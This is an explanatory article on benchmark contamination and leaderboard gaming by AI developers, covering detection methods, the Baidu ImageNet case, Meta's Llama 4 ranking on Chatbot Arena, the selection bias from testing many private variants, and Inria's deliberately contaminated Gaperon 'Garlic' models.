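# Benchmark contamination by AI developers: incentives, detection and the validity of scores

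## What benchmark contamination is and when it counts as gaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark's test questions, or close copies of them, whether or not anyone intended it. A contaminated model may do well only because its training data contained the answers, and in that case its score is a poor guide to how it would handle new questions of the same kind. Scores matter commercially as well as scientifically. Technology executives now recite them to shareholders, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

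MBPP is a typical benchmark, made up of short Python exercises. Item 297 is "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." A correct program turns [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. The evaluator gives the model the instruction, runs the model's code on a few prepared inputs, and marks the item as solved if the outputs are right. The items that count towards the reported score form the test set, and a model's score is the share of them it solves. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by such scores or by users' votes.

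A score on a programming benchmark is useful because it suggests how well a model will do on other programming tasks. This inference depends on keeping training and test data separate, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes as fundamental. The training and test examples must come independently from the same source, and the developer must fit the model on the training examples alone. To measure what happens when this separation fails, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), further trained Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on exact copies of half the test items in MBPP, a programming benchmark. Accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points, to 63.0%, on the items it had trained on, and by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error, on the other half.

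GPT-4 is a cruder example. OpenAI had reported strong results, and no contamination, on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a small later check by an outsider, in which the model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

### When the training data came with the test

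For decades, benchmark designers supplied both the training data and the test data. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech that first appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had this split, which later became standard, according to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021). ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, had it too. Competitors trained on the same photographs, so a higher score indicated a better method.

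The worry in those years was overuse of the test set. Thousands of researchers compared variants of their models on the same test images and might have been tuning to their quirks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, kept to a similar upload period and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top-ranked model from 82.9% to 72.2%.

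To find the cause, they split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is a model's error rate on the old test set and L_S′ its error rate on the new one. L_D and L_D′ are the error rates it would have on an endless supply of images from the old and new sources. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of fitting a model to the particular images in the old test set. Training on the test set is the extreme form of this. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which arises if one source is harder than the other. The last bracket is sampling luck, which accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 images.

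The later models, which had been through the most rounds of tuning, tended to lose slightly less accuracy than the earlier ones, although they should have lost the most if adaptation had caused the drop. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues could also recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, and they concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones. A lower score on a remade test is therefore not evidence of contamination by itself.

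The one notorious scandal of the period involved the test server for the ImageNet challenge, where the organisers scored entries themselves and allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48. The organisers explained that so many tries let a team pick whichever of many near-identical models scores best by chance, and also use the test data to guide its research. They asked the team not to take part for twelve months.

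Ren Wu, who led the work, apologised. In a defence printed by AIwire (2015), he argued that the limit applied to each person, so a paper with five authors was entitled to about 260 submissions. He conceded that the team had twice made more than ten in a week. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that Baidu's own review found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that the company dismissed Wu. Benchmark gaming is any action taken to raise a score or rank without a matching gain in the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. The Baidu case fits this definition even though the organisers did not allege that the company had trained on test images, which shows that gaming does not require contamination.

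Developers of language models train on whatever text they can gather, much of it from the open web, and decide for themselves what to include. Zhang and colleagues describe a split in which the developer now chooses the training set and often keeps it secret, while the benchmark's designer chooses the test set and often publishes it. Outsiders who read the score can no longer check that the two sets are separate. Model rankings held up very well on ImageNet, but Hardt argues that a language model may now come first because its training data was closer to the test.

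### Forms of contamination and how they enter

Developers pre-train a language model on bulk text, often mid-train it on a smaller selected mix, and then post-train it with instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) and reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with a reward for success). Test material can enter at each stage and in several forms.

| Form | What it would be for the list-flattening item | Where it can enter |
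|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The instruction and its reference solution, word for word | Pre-training, through scraped copies of the benchmark; post-training, through collections of exercises |
| Rephrasing or translation | The same task in other words, or in another human or programming language | Any stage, including machine-written exercises in mid-training and post-training |
| Question without answer | The instruction alone | Pre-training, through scraped pages; post-training, through stored user prompts |
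| Source text | A tutorial from which the writer of the exercise took it | Mainly pre-training |

Reading-comprehension tests are often contaminated through their source text. SQuAD, for example, asks questions about passages from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trains on. Less obviously, anyone who tests a model through a company's online service sends the company the questions, and the company may keep them to train its next model. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) adds that a contaminated model can pass test material to another model by writing its training data, which the developer may never notice. An agent that looks up answers on the web or in a database during the test is a separate problem, since its training data may be clean.

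Researchers disagree about where contamination begins, and Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) find no unified definition in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*. The disagreement is mostly about whether test questions count without their answers. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. This definition excludes questions without answers, though Palavalli and colleagues accept that training on them will probably raise scores, and they name other researchers who do count them. The exclusion looks fragile in practice because a developer that has the questions can pay people to write the answers, which Leech and colleagues put in the same category as stealing the test.

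Rephrasings are the hardest form to find. Decontamination, which means finding test items in training data and removing them, usually relies on matching text. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words or word pieces, and GPT-4's looked for shared strings of 50 characters. In Olmo 3's pre-training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a program that performs the same task as MBPP item 297 but has no long string in common with the MBPP solution. The program's input is described as a list that may contain other lists. The program calls itself on each inner list, whereas the MBPP solution keeps a stack of items still to process. When the team applied published decontamination methods to the near-copies they had confirmed, the best single method removed 6.5% of those for Codeforces problems, and all methods together removed 0.57% of those for MBPP.

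By their count, every MBPP item had at least one such near-copy in Olmo 3's data, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds because flattening a list is a common exercise, and a large body of code will contain solutions to it even if MBPP has never leaked. The definition also counts training examples that pose a more general task than the test item. The Codeforces figure is more telling because contest problems are less standard, though the easier ones were more likely to have a near-copy.

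Benchmark designers can protect a test with little effort by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of the test set, as BIG-bench does. Developers can then remove every document that contains the string from their training data, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on the files. Zhang and colleagues list the weaknesses of this method. Designers use canaries inconsistently, copies of a test circulate without them, and anyone can strip them out. A page that merely discusses the string can raise a false alarm, while rephrased test items and source text don't contain the string. Above all, the filter works only if the developer chooses to run it.

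### The test set and the test task

Training on the test task means training on material that resembles the benchmark in content or format but does not contain its items. For MBPP, that could be ten thousand other short Python exercises. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and give examples from published models. Some developers mix instruction data or question-and-answer templates into pre-training, and others choose their pre-training mix by how trial models score on benchmarks. The paper treats these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than as malpractice. They still distort comparisons, because a weaker model that has trained more on the test task can outscore a stronger one.

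The two practices are distinct in principle but harder to separate by their effects, because training on leaked items can also raise scores on items that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scores near chance on those, so the comparison is weak. In a second trial, they mixed near-copies of benchmark items into ordinary training data at their estimate of the natural rate, four per 10,000 examples for each item. Three models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items than versions trained without the near-copies.

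Studies seem to conflict on whether any similar material has this effect. In the MuSR experiment, training on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to the test, excluding near-copies, changed almost nothing. Palavalli and colleagues, working with the much older and smaller GPT-2 Large, found that other examples from the same dataset often helped as much as the test items themselves. The most likely explanation is that their examples shared the test's source and format, while the texts in the MuSR experiment were only the closest matches in a general collection. If so, a developer can get much of the benefit of contamination without breaking any rule.

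### Deliberate inclusion, neglect and accident

Test items can end up in training data because somebody put them there knowingly, because a developer with no reward for searching searched little or not at all, or because they slipped past a reasonable search. The resulting data may be identical in each case, so intent is hard to prove from a score or even from the data. In their catalogue of questionable practices, Leech and colleagues mark training on a scraped test set as plausibly accidental, but they do not give that mark to rephrasing test items in order to train on them. They do give it to near-copies, so finding a rephrased item does not settle whether anyone rephrased it on purpose.

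Olmo 3 is a good example of accidental contamination. Its developers ran a decontamination procedure and reported results on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, but at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set appeared word for word in their reinforcement-learning data. They have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data were public, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would penalize developers for making their data public.

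Neglect is harder to document. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, with results published before September 2024, and found that nine came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four had open training data, and five had published statistics. Developers that published nothing may still have checked, and three more supplied information after the researchers approached them. But developers have an incentive not to check, because the search costs money and a thorough one can only lower their own scores, and nobody requires them to do it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests, but Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that AI evaluations have no proctors, identity checks or appeals.

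Contamination is "rational" for a developer, in the economic sense, if its expected benefit to the developer exceeds its expected harm. The benefit is mostly the commercial value of a higher rank, and the harm includes the risk of exposure. Calling contamination rational does not accuse a developer of it, since a developer can have the incentive and not act on it. According to Leech and colleagues, training on the test set does not serve a scientist's aims but may serve those of a business. They object only when the business then presents the score as a scientific result.

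Whether contamination counts as gaming therefore depends on the developer's purpose. Accidental contamination inflates a score, but it is not gaming. Deliberately including test data is gaming if the purpose is a better score, but not if the purpose is, for example, an experiment that the developer discloses. A developer that skips the search for contamination because it expects to lose points is also gaming the benchmark, whereas skipping it because no customer or reviewer has ever asked is merely careless, though it harms rivals on the leaderboard just as much.

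## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: what a leaderboard rank is worth

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives near the top a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick on Chatbot Arena, then the most prominent public ranking of language models. University researchers launched the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Because visitors write the prompts, the site has no fixed test set that could leak, which is a large part of its appeal.

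The rating put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the press led with this result. The headline of Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*, for example, said that Llama 4 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3 on the Arena.

### Two Mavericks

Voters on Chatbot Arena rated a different version of Maverick from the one Meta released for download. In launch week, Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many users had found Maverick behaving very differently on the Arena than elsewhere, and explained that Meta's announcement had described the Arena model as an "experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also noted that the ranked model was a variant tuned for conversation.

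The Arena's operators responded in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected of developers. They published more than 2,000 of the contests, said they were updating their rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the site. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, they also decided to score only the unmodified version. That version ranked below GPT-4o and two older rivals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a user's post of 11 April, which Tech Edition reprints, it is listed as 32nd.

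That rank may understate the released model's ability. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The experimental version owed some of its success to presentation. The Decoder reported that it dropped from second to fifth under the Arena's "style control" setting, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

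### What Meta denied and what it conceded

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The writer claimed to have offered their resignation over Llama 4 and alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training to make the results look acceptable. The post gave no evidence, and Neowin treated it as a rumour. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called the claim "simply not true" (ITPro, *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*). He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to differences in how cloud services ran the models (Digital Watch, *Meta’s AI benchmarking practices under scrutiny*).

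Former Meta staff have commented on the matter without settling it. Susan Zhang, who had moved to Google DeepMind, joked that Meta should at least cite its earlier work. According to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, she had previously shared a study that found more than half the test samples of several well-known benchmarks in Llama 1's pre-training data. That finding concerns a much older model, and careless web scraping could produce the same overlap. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

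These admissions concern the choice of version and suggest that the practice went beyond the Arena. They do not support the allegation about test sets, which remains a rumour that Meta has flatly denied. The experimental Maverick may well have deserved its rank, in the sense that voters liked its answers. But Meta cited the rank as evidence of Maverick's "performance to cost ratio", a claim about the product, and customers could not get the model that had earned the rank.

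### How votes become ratings

The simplest ranking would use the share of contests that each model wins, but a model that had met only weak opponents would then come out too high. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that is also common in sport and online games. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The Arena's software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess. On the usual version of that scale, a model with a 400-point lead is favored ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of contests, and a 20-point lead means winning 53%. Beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and models that have never been matched directly can be compared through common opponents.

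Models near the top of the leaderboard have similar scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model would beat the 20th in only 58% of contests. That is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of three points per place, so an error of 20 points could move a model by about seven places.

The method works only if the contests fairly sample each model's performance, the tasks stay much the same and enough contests connect the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Arena fell short on all three conditions. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. The Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired, so many ratings reflected an older mix of prompts.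 In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The Arena has since promised to mark retired models clearly.

### The best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of April 2025, mainly criticized private testing. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the Arena. Between January and March 2025, the team sampled 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who they were. They attributed 27 unreleased variants to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found 16 more from Meta on the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. They could not identify another 14 variants. Models' answers about their own origin are not fully reliable, so the counts are approximate.

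A developer could test many variants in private and publish the score of one. This inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because each measured rating contains some luck and the developer picks the luckiest. If F(x) is the chance that one measured rating falls below x, the chance that all N ratings do is F(x)^N. Singh and colleagues show that the best rating exceeds the average one by

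E[best] − E[one] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

The right-hand side is positive whenever there are at least two variants and any luck in the measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 variants comes out almost exactly two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and in direct proportion to the error:

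| Variants tested | Average excess with an error of 10 points | Average excess with an error of 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. Two different variants of a larger Aya model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

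LMArena disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. It also rejected a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* because it assumed an arbitrary spread of ratings. The paper reports that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

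The Arena's own figure is believable. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's measured win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6.3 rating points. The last column of the table uses this error, and its figure for 50 variants is close to the Arena's. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many votes a score is based on when it is published. Votes cast after the developer chooses a variant carry no selection bias, and once they equal the earlier votes in number, they halve the excess. But launch-day headlines report the score when it is most inflated. The Arena has promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it will label the score "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 fresh votes.

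Luck on this scale cannot explain a fall of 30 places. The Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that when a developer picks its best-scoring variant, the score reflects both luck and real differences in quality. New votes remove the effect of luck but confirm the differences in quality, and the Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair defence when the developer then releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do.

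The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues say an unstated policy let favoured companies test models privately, and they found no academic laboratory among the testers. LMArena answers that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025.

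Public entries have a similar weakness. Hays and colleagues treated the Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as true and simulated a developer entering copies of the same model. One extra copy raised the best rank of some models by seven places or more, and the gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair. They propose that developers rank their own entries before seeing the results. The site would then cap each entry's score at the lowest score among the entries its developer had ranked above it. A second copy could never finish above the one ranked first, so entering it would bring almost no advantage.

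### Training on the voters' prompts

Developers who run their own models also receive the visitor's prompt from each contest their models enter. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena objected to the open-source figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is largely about how to label the models and doesn't affect the estimates for OpenAI and Google. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. Developers also get more data by entering private variants. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

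To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests and the total amount of training held constant. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. The gain of "up to 112%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from the first figure to the last. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

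LMArena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the Arena, which is a reasonable objection to the exact figure. ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the Arena's (a correlation of 98.6%), but that agreement may not hold for a model tuned to this kind of prompt. The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts. Singh and colleagues think developers probably exploit their Arena data in this way, but the paper doesn't document a case.

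The Arena case is related to contamination but is not an example of it. Arena has no secret test set to leak, and a developer that trains on last month's prompts is mostly training on the test task, not on the questions its model will face. The distinction is not clean, however, because some prompts recur. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches. Publishing only the best result adds a second distortion, which the ImageNet organisers also objected to in Baidu's case.

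### What a rank buys

The clearest benefit of a high rank is publicity, as the Beebom headline shows. There is much less evidence that it brings in money. Willison wrote in April 2025 that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated based on Arena scores, but this was a commentator's judgement. Hays and colleagues say that consumers and investors treat the rankings as a credible signal, and that organisations need such comparisons when they buy, but they cite others for the first point and measure neither. Branford and Kraft argue that the winners on benchmarks gain downloads, citations and public trust, but they also don't measure this. None of them links a contract or a funding round to a leaderboard rank.

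There is some data on adoption. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Models within 150 points of the Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the text processed. But a good model will attract both votes and customers even if no customer looks at the ranking. The band is also wide, since a model 150 points behind the leader still wins about 30% of contests between the two. The figures therefore suggest that customers avoid models far behind the leader, but do not show whether first place is worth more than fifth.

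Download counts, by contrast, show that many users choose a model for its size and convenience rather than its rank. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the most-downloaded language models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 30 September 2025. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, came first with 11.6 million downloads, and most of the top ten had eight billion parameters or fewer. Downloads are a poor measure of commercial value, though, because researchers and automated tests repeatedly download small models.

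Developers' behaviour is indirect evidence of what a rank is worth. Meta apparently tested dozens of variants and put the Arena rating among the main points of its announcement, so it must have expected some return. But private testing costs little, so even a small expected return would justify it. In this case the return was short-lived. When Fortune reported on Meta's next model, Muse Spark, a year later, it recalled that Llama 4 had been widely criticised as a dud and brought up the benchmark manipulation again. A better test of a rank's value would compare the sales of equally good models that luck had placed several ranks apart.

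### How a shared leaderboard steers investment

Even if nobody can put a price on a rank, developers who care about how they compare with rivals will spend money differently because of it. Raman and colleagues describe this as a game. Each developer i divides its investment x_i among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and a production function turns the investment into capability levels θ_i. Its payoff is its average chance of beating the other N − 1 developers, minus the cost:

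u_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_j Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(Σ_k x_ik)

Here j indexes the rivals and k the capabilities, w_k is the weight of capability k in the ranking, σ converts a lead into a probability of winning, and c is the cost of the total investment. Whoever sets the weights influences where developers invest, because a higher weight on a capability makes improving it more valuable to all of them.

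Raman and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. If all developers turn money into capability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. Differences in their strengths can prevent this. In one example, two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities. Each is four times as productive in one capability as in the other, and they have opposite strengths. A unit of investment costs 1/18. When each has invested one unit in its strength, a little more investment there returns 1/18 per unit, which just covers the cost. The same money spent on its weakness would return only 1/36, so neither developer tries to catch up in its weaker capability.

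Developers' Arena scores converged between March 2024 and September 2026. For every additional ten points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth shrank by 53%, and its lead over the 50th by 66%. Some developers kept their particular strengths, however. Cohere's models, for instance, stayed relatively good at creative writing. The pattern fits the theory, but Raman and colleagues caution that it does not show that the leaderboard caused the convergence. Developers also learn from one another's methods and respond to the same customers.

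In the game, a developer can improve its chances only by investing in capability, but on the real Arena it could also enter more variants and publish the best result. As ratings get closer, the few points it gains this way move it past more rivals.

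## Gaperon: a laboratory that trained on the test sets on purpose

Nobody outside Meta could check whether Llama 4's training data included test sets, but a team at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, has since trained its own models on test sets and published the results. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The team selected web text for its linguistic quality, and the resulting models wrote well but scored poorly on benchmarks. An AI judge preferred the 8B model's continuations of scientific abstracts to those of Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2, although both did better on tests of science and general knowledge. The team then asked how far its scores would rise if it trained on the tests.

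The Inria team called the contaminated models "Garlic" and released them openly. Because the team declared the experiment openly, it is not gaming. *Gaperon-Garlic-1125-8B*, the information page for the 8B version, declares all the model's benchmark scores invalid for fair comparison and requires users to disclose the contamination.

### Test questions in the last phase of training

The team gathered more than 40 English and French benchmarks, including their test sets, into one collection. It shuffled the order of the answer options where it could, which makes the items harder to memorise and the leak harder to detect. The team trained the 8B model on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly ordinary text, then on 400 billion tokens of a more selective mix. For the final 100 billion tokens, it replaced part of that mix with benchmark data, trying shares of up to 75% and releasing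 a version with about 50%. At the higher shares, training repeated the whole collection several hundred times.

The comparison models, called "Pepper", are only relatively clean. Slightly under 1% of their late training data came from the official training sets of the same benchmarks, which is training on the test task. The team had also decided not to decontaminate its data. The last 100 billion tokens of the 8B Pepper model's training came from a mix with far more instruction-like text than Garlic's, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the test sets.

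The table gives scores before and after contamination, in percent. Each prompt began with five solved examples.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, Pepper → Garlic | 8B, Pepper → Garlic | 24B, Pepper → Garlic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.8 → 39.1 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 55.9 → 70.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 51.8 → 53.5 | 72.7 → 74.5 | 75.6 → 88.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | not reported | 52.0 → 64.9 | 52.2 → 79.8 |
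| Average of all tests used | 58.2 → 58.6 | 67.1 → 70.1 | 65.9 → 81.1 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing and the largest gained 15 points. The averages cover somewhat different tests at each size, but ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag show the same pattern. At 24B, contamination made a weak model look competitive. Its average passed that of the larger OLMo-2-32B (79.3) and came close to Mistral Small's (81.5), a commercial developer's model of the same size.

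The effect was smaller at 8B. On tests without solved examples in the prompt, benchmark data had to make up 16% of the final mix before Garlic matched the average of Qwen-2-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With solved examples, the Garlic model in the table still trailed Llama 3.1 8B, at 72.2. Garlic's score on the French version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 71.9 to 56.7. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from memorising the tests completely.

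Part of the gain seems to come from familiarity with the format of benchmark questions. On the French version of Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, Garlic beat Pepper by 22 points when the prompt contained no examples, but by less than four when it contained five. The five examples alone raised Pepper's score from 49.1 to 73.9. On MMLU, the gap narrowed only from 19 points to 13, so Garlic had probably learned some of that test's answers as well.

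### What the contamination cost

To check whether the extra training had damaged the model's writing, the team had versions of the 8B model continue short children's stories. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the results from 1 to 5. As the share of benchmark data rose from zero to 50%, coherence, style and originality each lost about half a point, while grammar barely changed. This loss would not show up on a leaderboard that reports only multiple-choice scores, though a reader might notice it.

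Above 75%, the model memorised the benchmark items, and its scores depended so heavily on the exact wording of the prompt that they collapsed when the format changed slightly. The team therefore stopped at 75%. A developer that wanted to hide contamination would have good reason to stop much earlier, since the 8B model had already matched a respectable competitor at 16%.

### Benchmarks left out of the mix

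Testing a model on questions that have not leaked is the obvious way to expose contamination, and Godey and colleagues tried it with four benchmarks absent from their collection. On CareQA, a test of medical knowledge, Pepper scored 39.4. Garlic scored 55.2 with 8% benchmark data in the final mix, 56.3 with 16% and 54.8 with 50%. On PROST, which tests physical reasoning, the 50% version gained 3.5 points. Scores on StoryCloze and ANLI moved by about a point at most.

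The paper's abstract reports that contamination "improves performance on held-out benchmarks", but this rests mainly on one large gain, on CareQA. That gain still shows how a new test can fail to catch contamination. EuroLLM-9B, a comparable European model, scores 51.9 on CareQA. Pepper scored 12 points lower than that and Garlic scored higher, so CareQA would have seemed to confirm Garlic's contaminated scores to a customer who distrusted them.

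The team did not establish why scores on CareQA improved. Familiarity with multiple-choice questions is a likely cause, because the full gain appeared at the lowest share of benchmark data and did not grow with more of it. Shared content may also have helped, since MMLU has medical subjects such as anatomy. If Garlic learned some medicine from the leaked questions, part of the improvement is real. Even then, the score would not be a fair comparison between models, because another model could have made the same gain by training on the same material.

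The result also seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues, in which training on a benchmark mostly did not raise scores on related ones. But they trained on one benchmark at a time, while Inria trained on more than 40, and a new test is more likely to resemble at least one of 40 leaked benchmarks than any particular one. Some of the earlier control tests were also poorly matched. For example, science questions were used as a control for logic puzzles.

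A sharp drop on a new test can therefore still be a sign of contamination, provided the new test is no harder than the old one. The lack of a drop is much weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because training on the leaked tests may also raise its score on a new test that is similar in format or subject.

### Leaks that nobody chose

The Garlic mixes contain far more test data than is likely to get in by accident. To see how much gets in through ordinary data collection, Godey and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, predecessors of Olmo 3, for the exact text of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's. One source was an educational website that had published much of MMLU's electrical-engineering section, with answers and explanations.

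These rates are rough estimates. The search missed questions with altered formatting, and it counted generic ones, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", that could appear in text unrelated to the benchmark. It also looked only for the question, so a match does not mean the model saw the answer.

Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked questions can overstate the effect of a leak. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest of MMLU, but nine other models, most of them trained on different data, also did better on the matched questions, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. Garlic had the largest gap, even though its final training phase included both matched and unmatched test questions. Godey and colleagues suspect that Garlic more easily memorised questions that had appeared earlier in its training. The matched questions may also be easier, or cover material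 that appears on many websites.

HellaSwag has a similar problem with its source text. Many of its passages come from the how-to site WikiHow, and the rest come from video captions. Among the WikiHow items, 19% had an exact match in OLMo-2's training data, typically with a dozen copies each. OLMo-2-1B scored 76.7% on the matched items and 72.4% on the WikiHow items overall. Most of the gap between Gaperon and its competitors on HellaSwag came from the WikiHow items, but the team could not tell whether the competitors had been trained on the pages or were just better at this kind of text.

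### How a quality filter concentrates leaked questions

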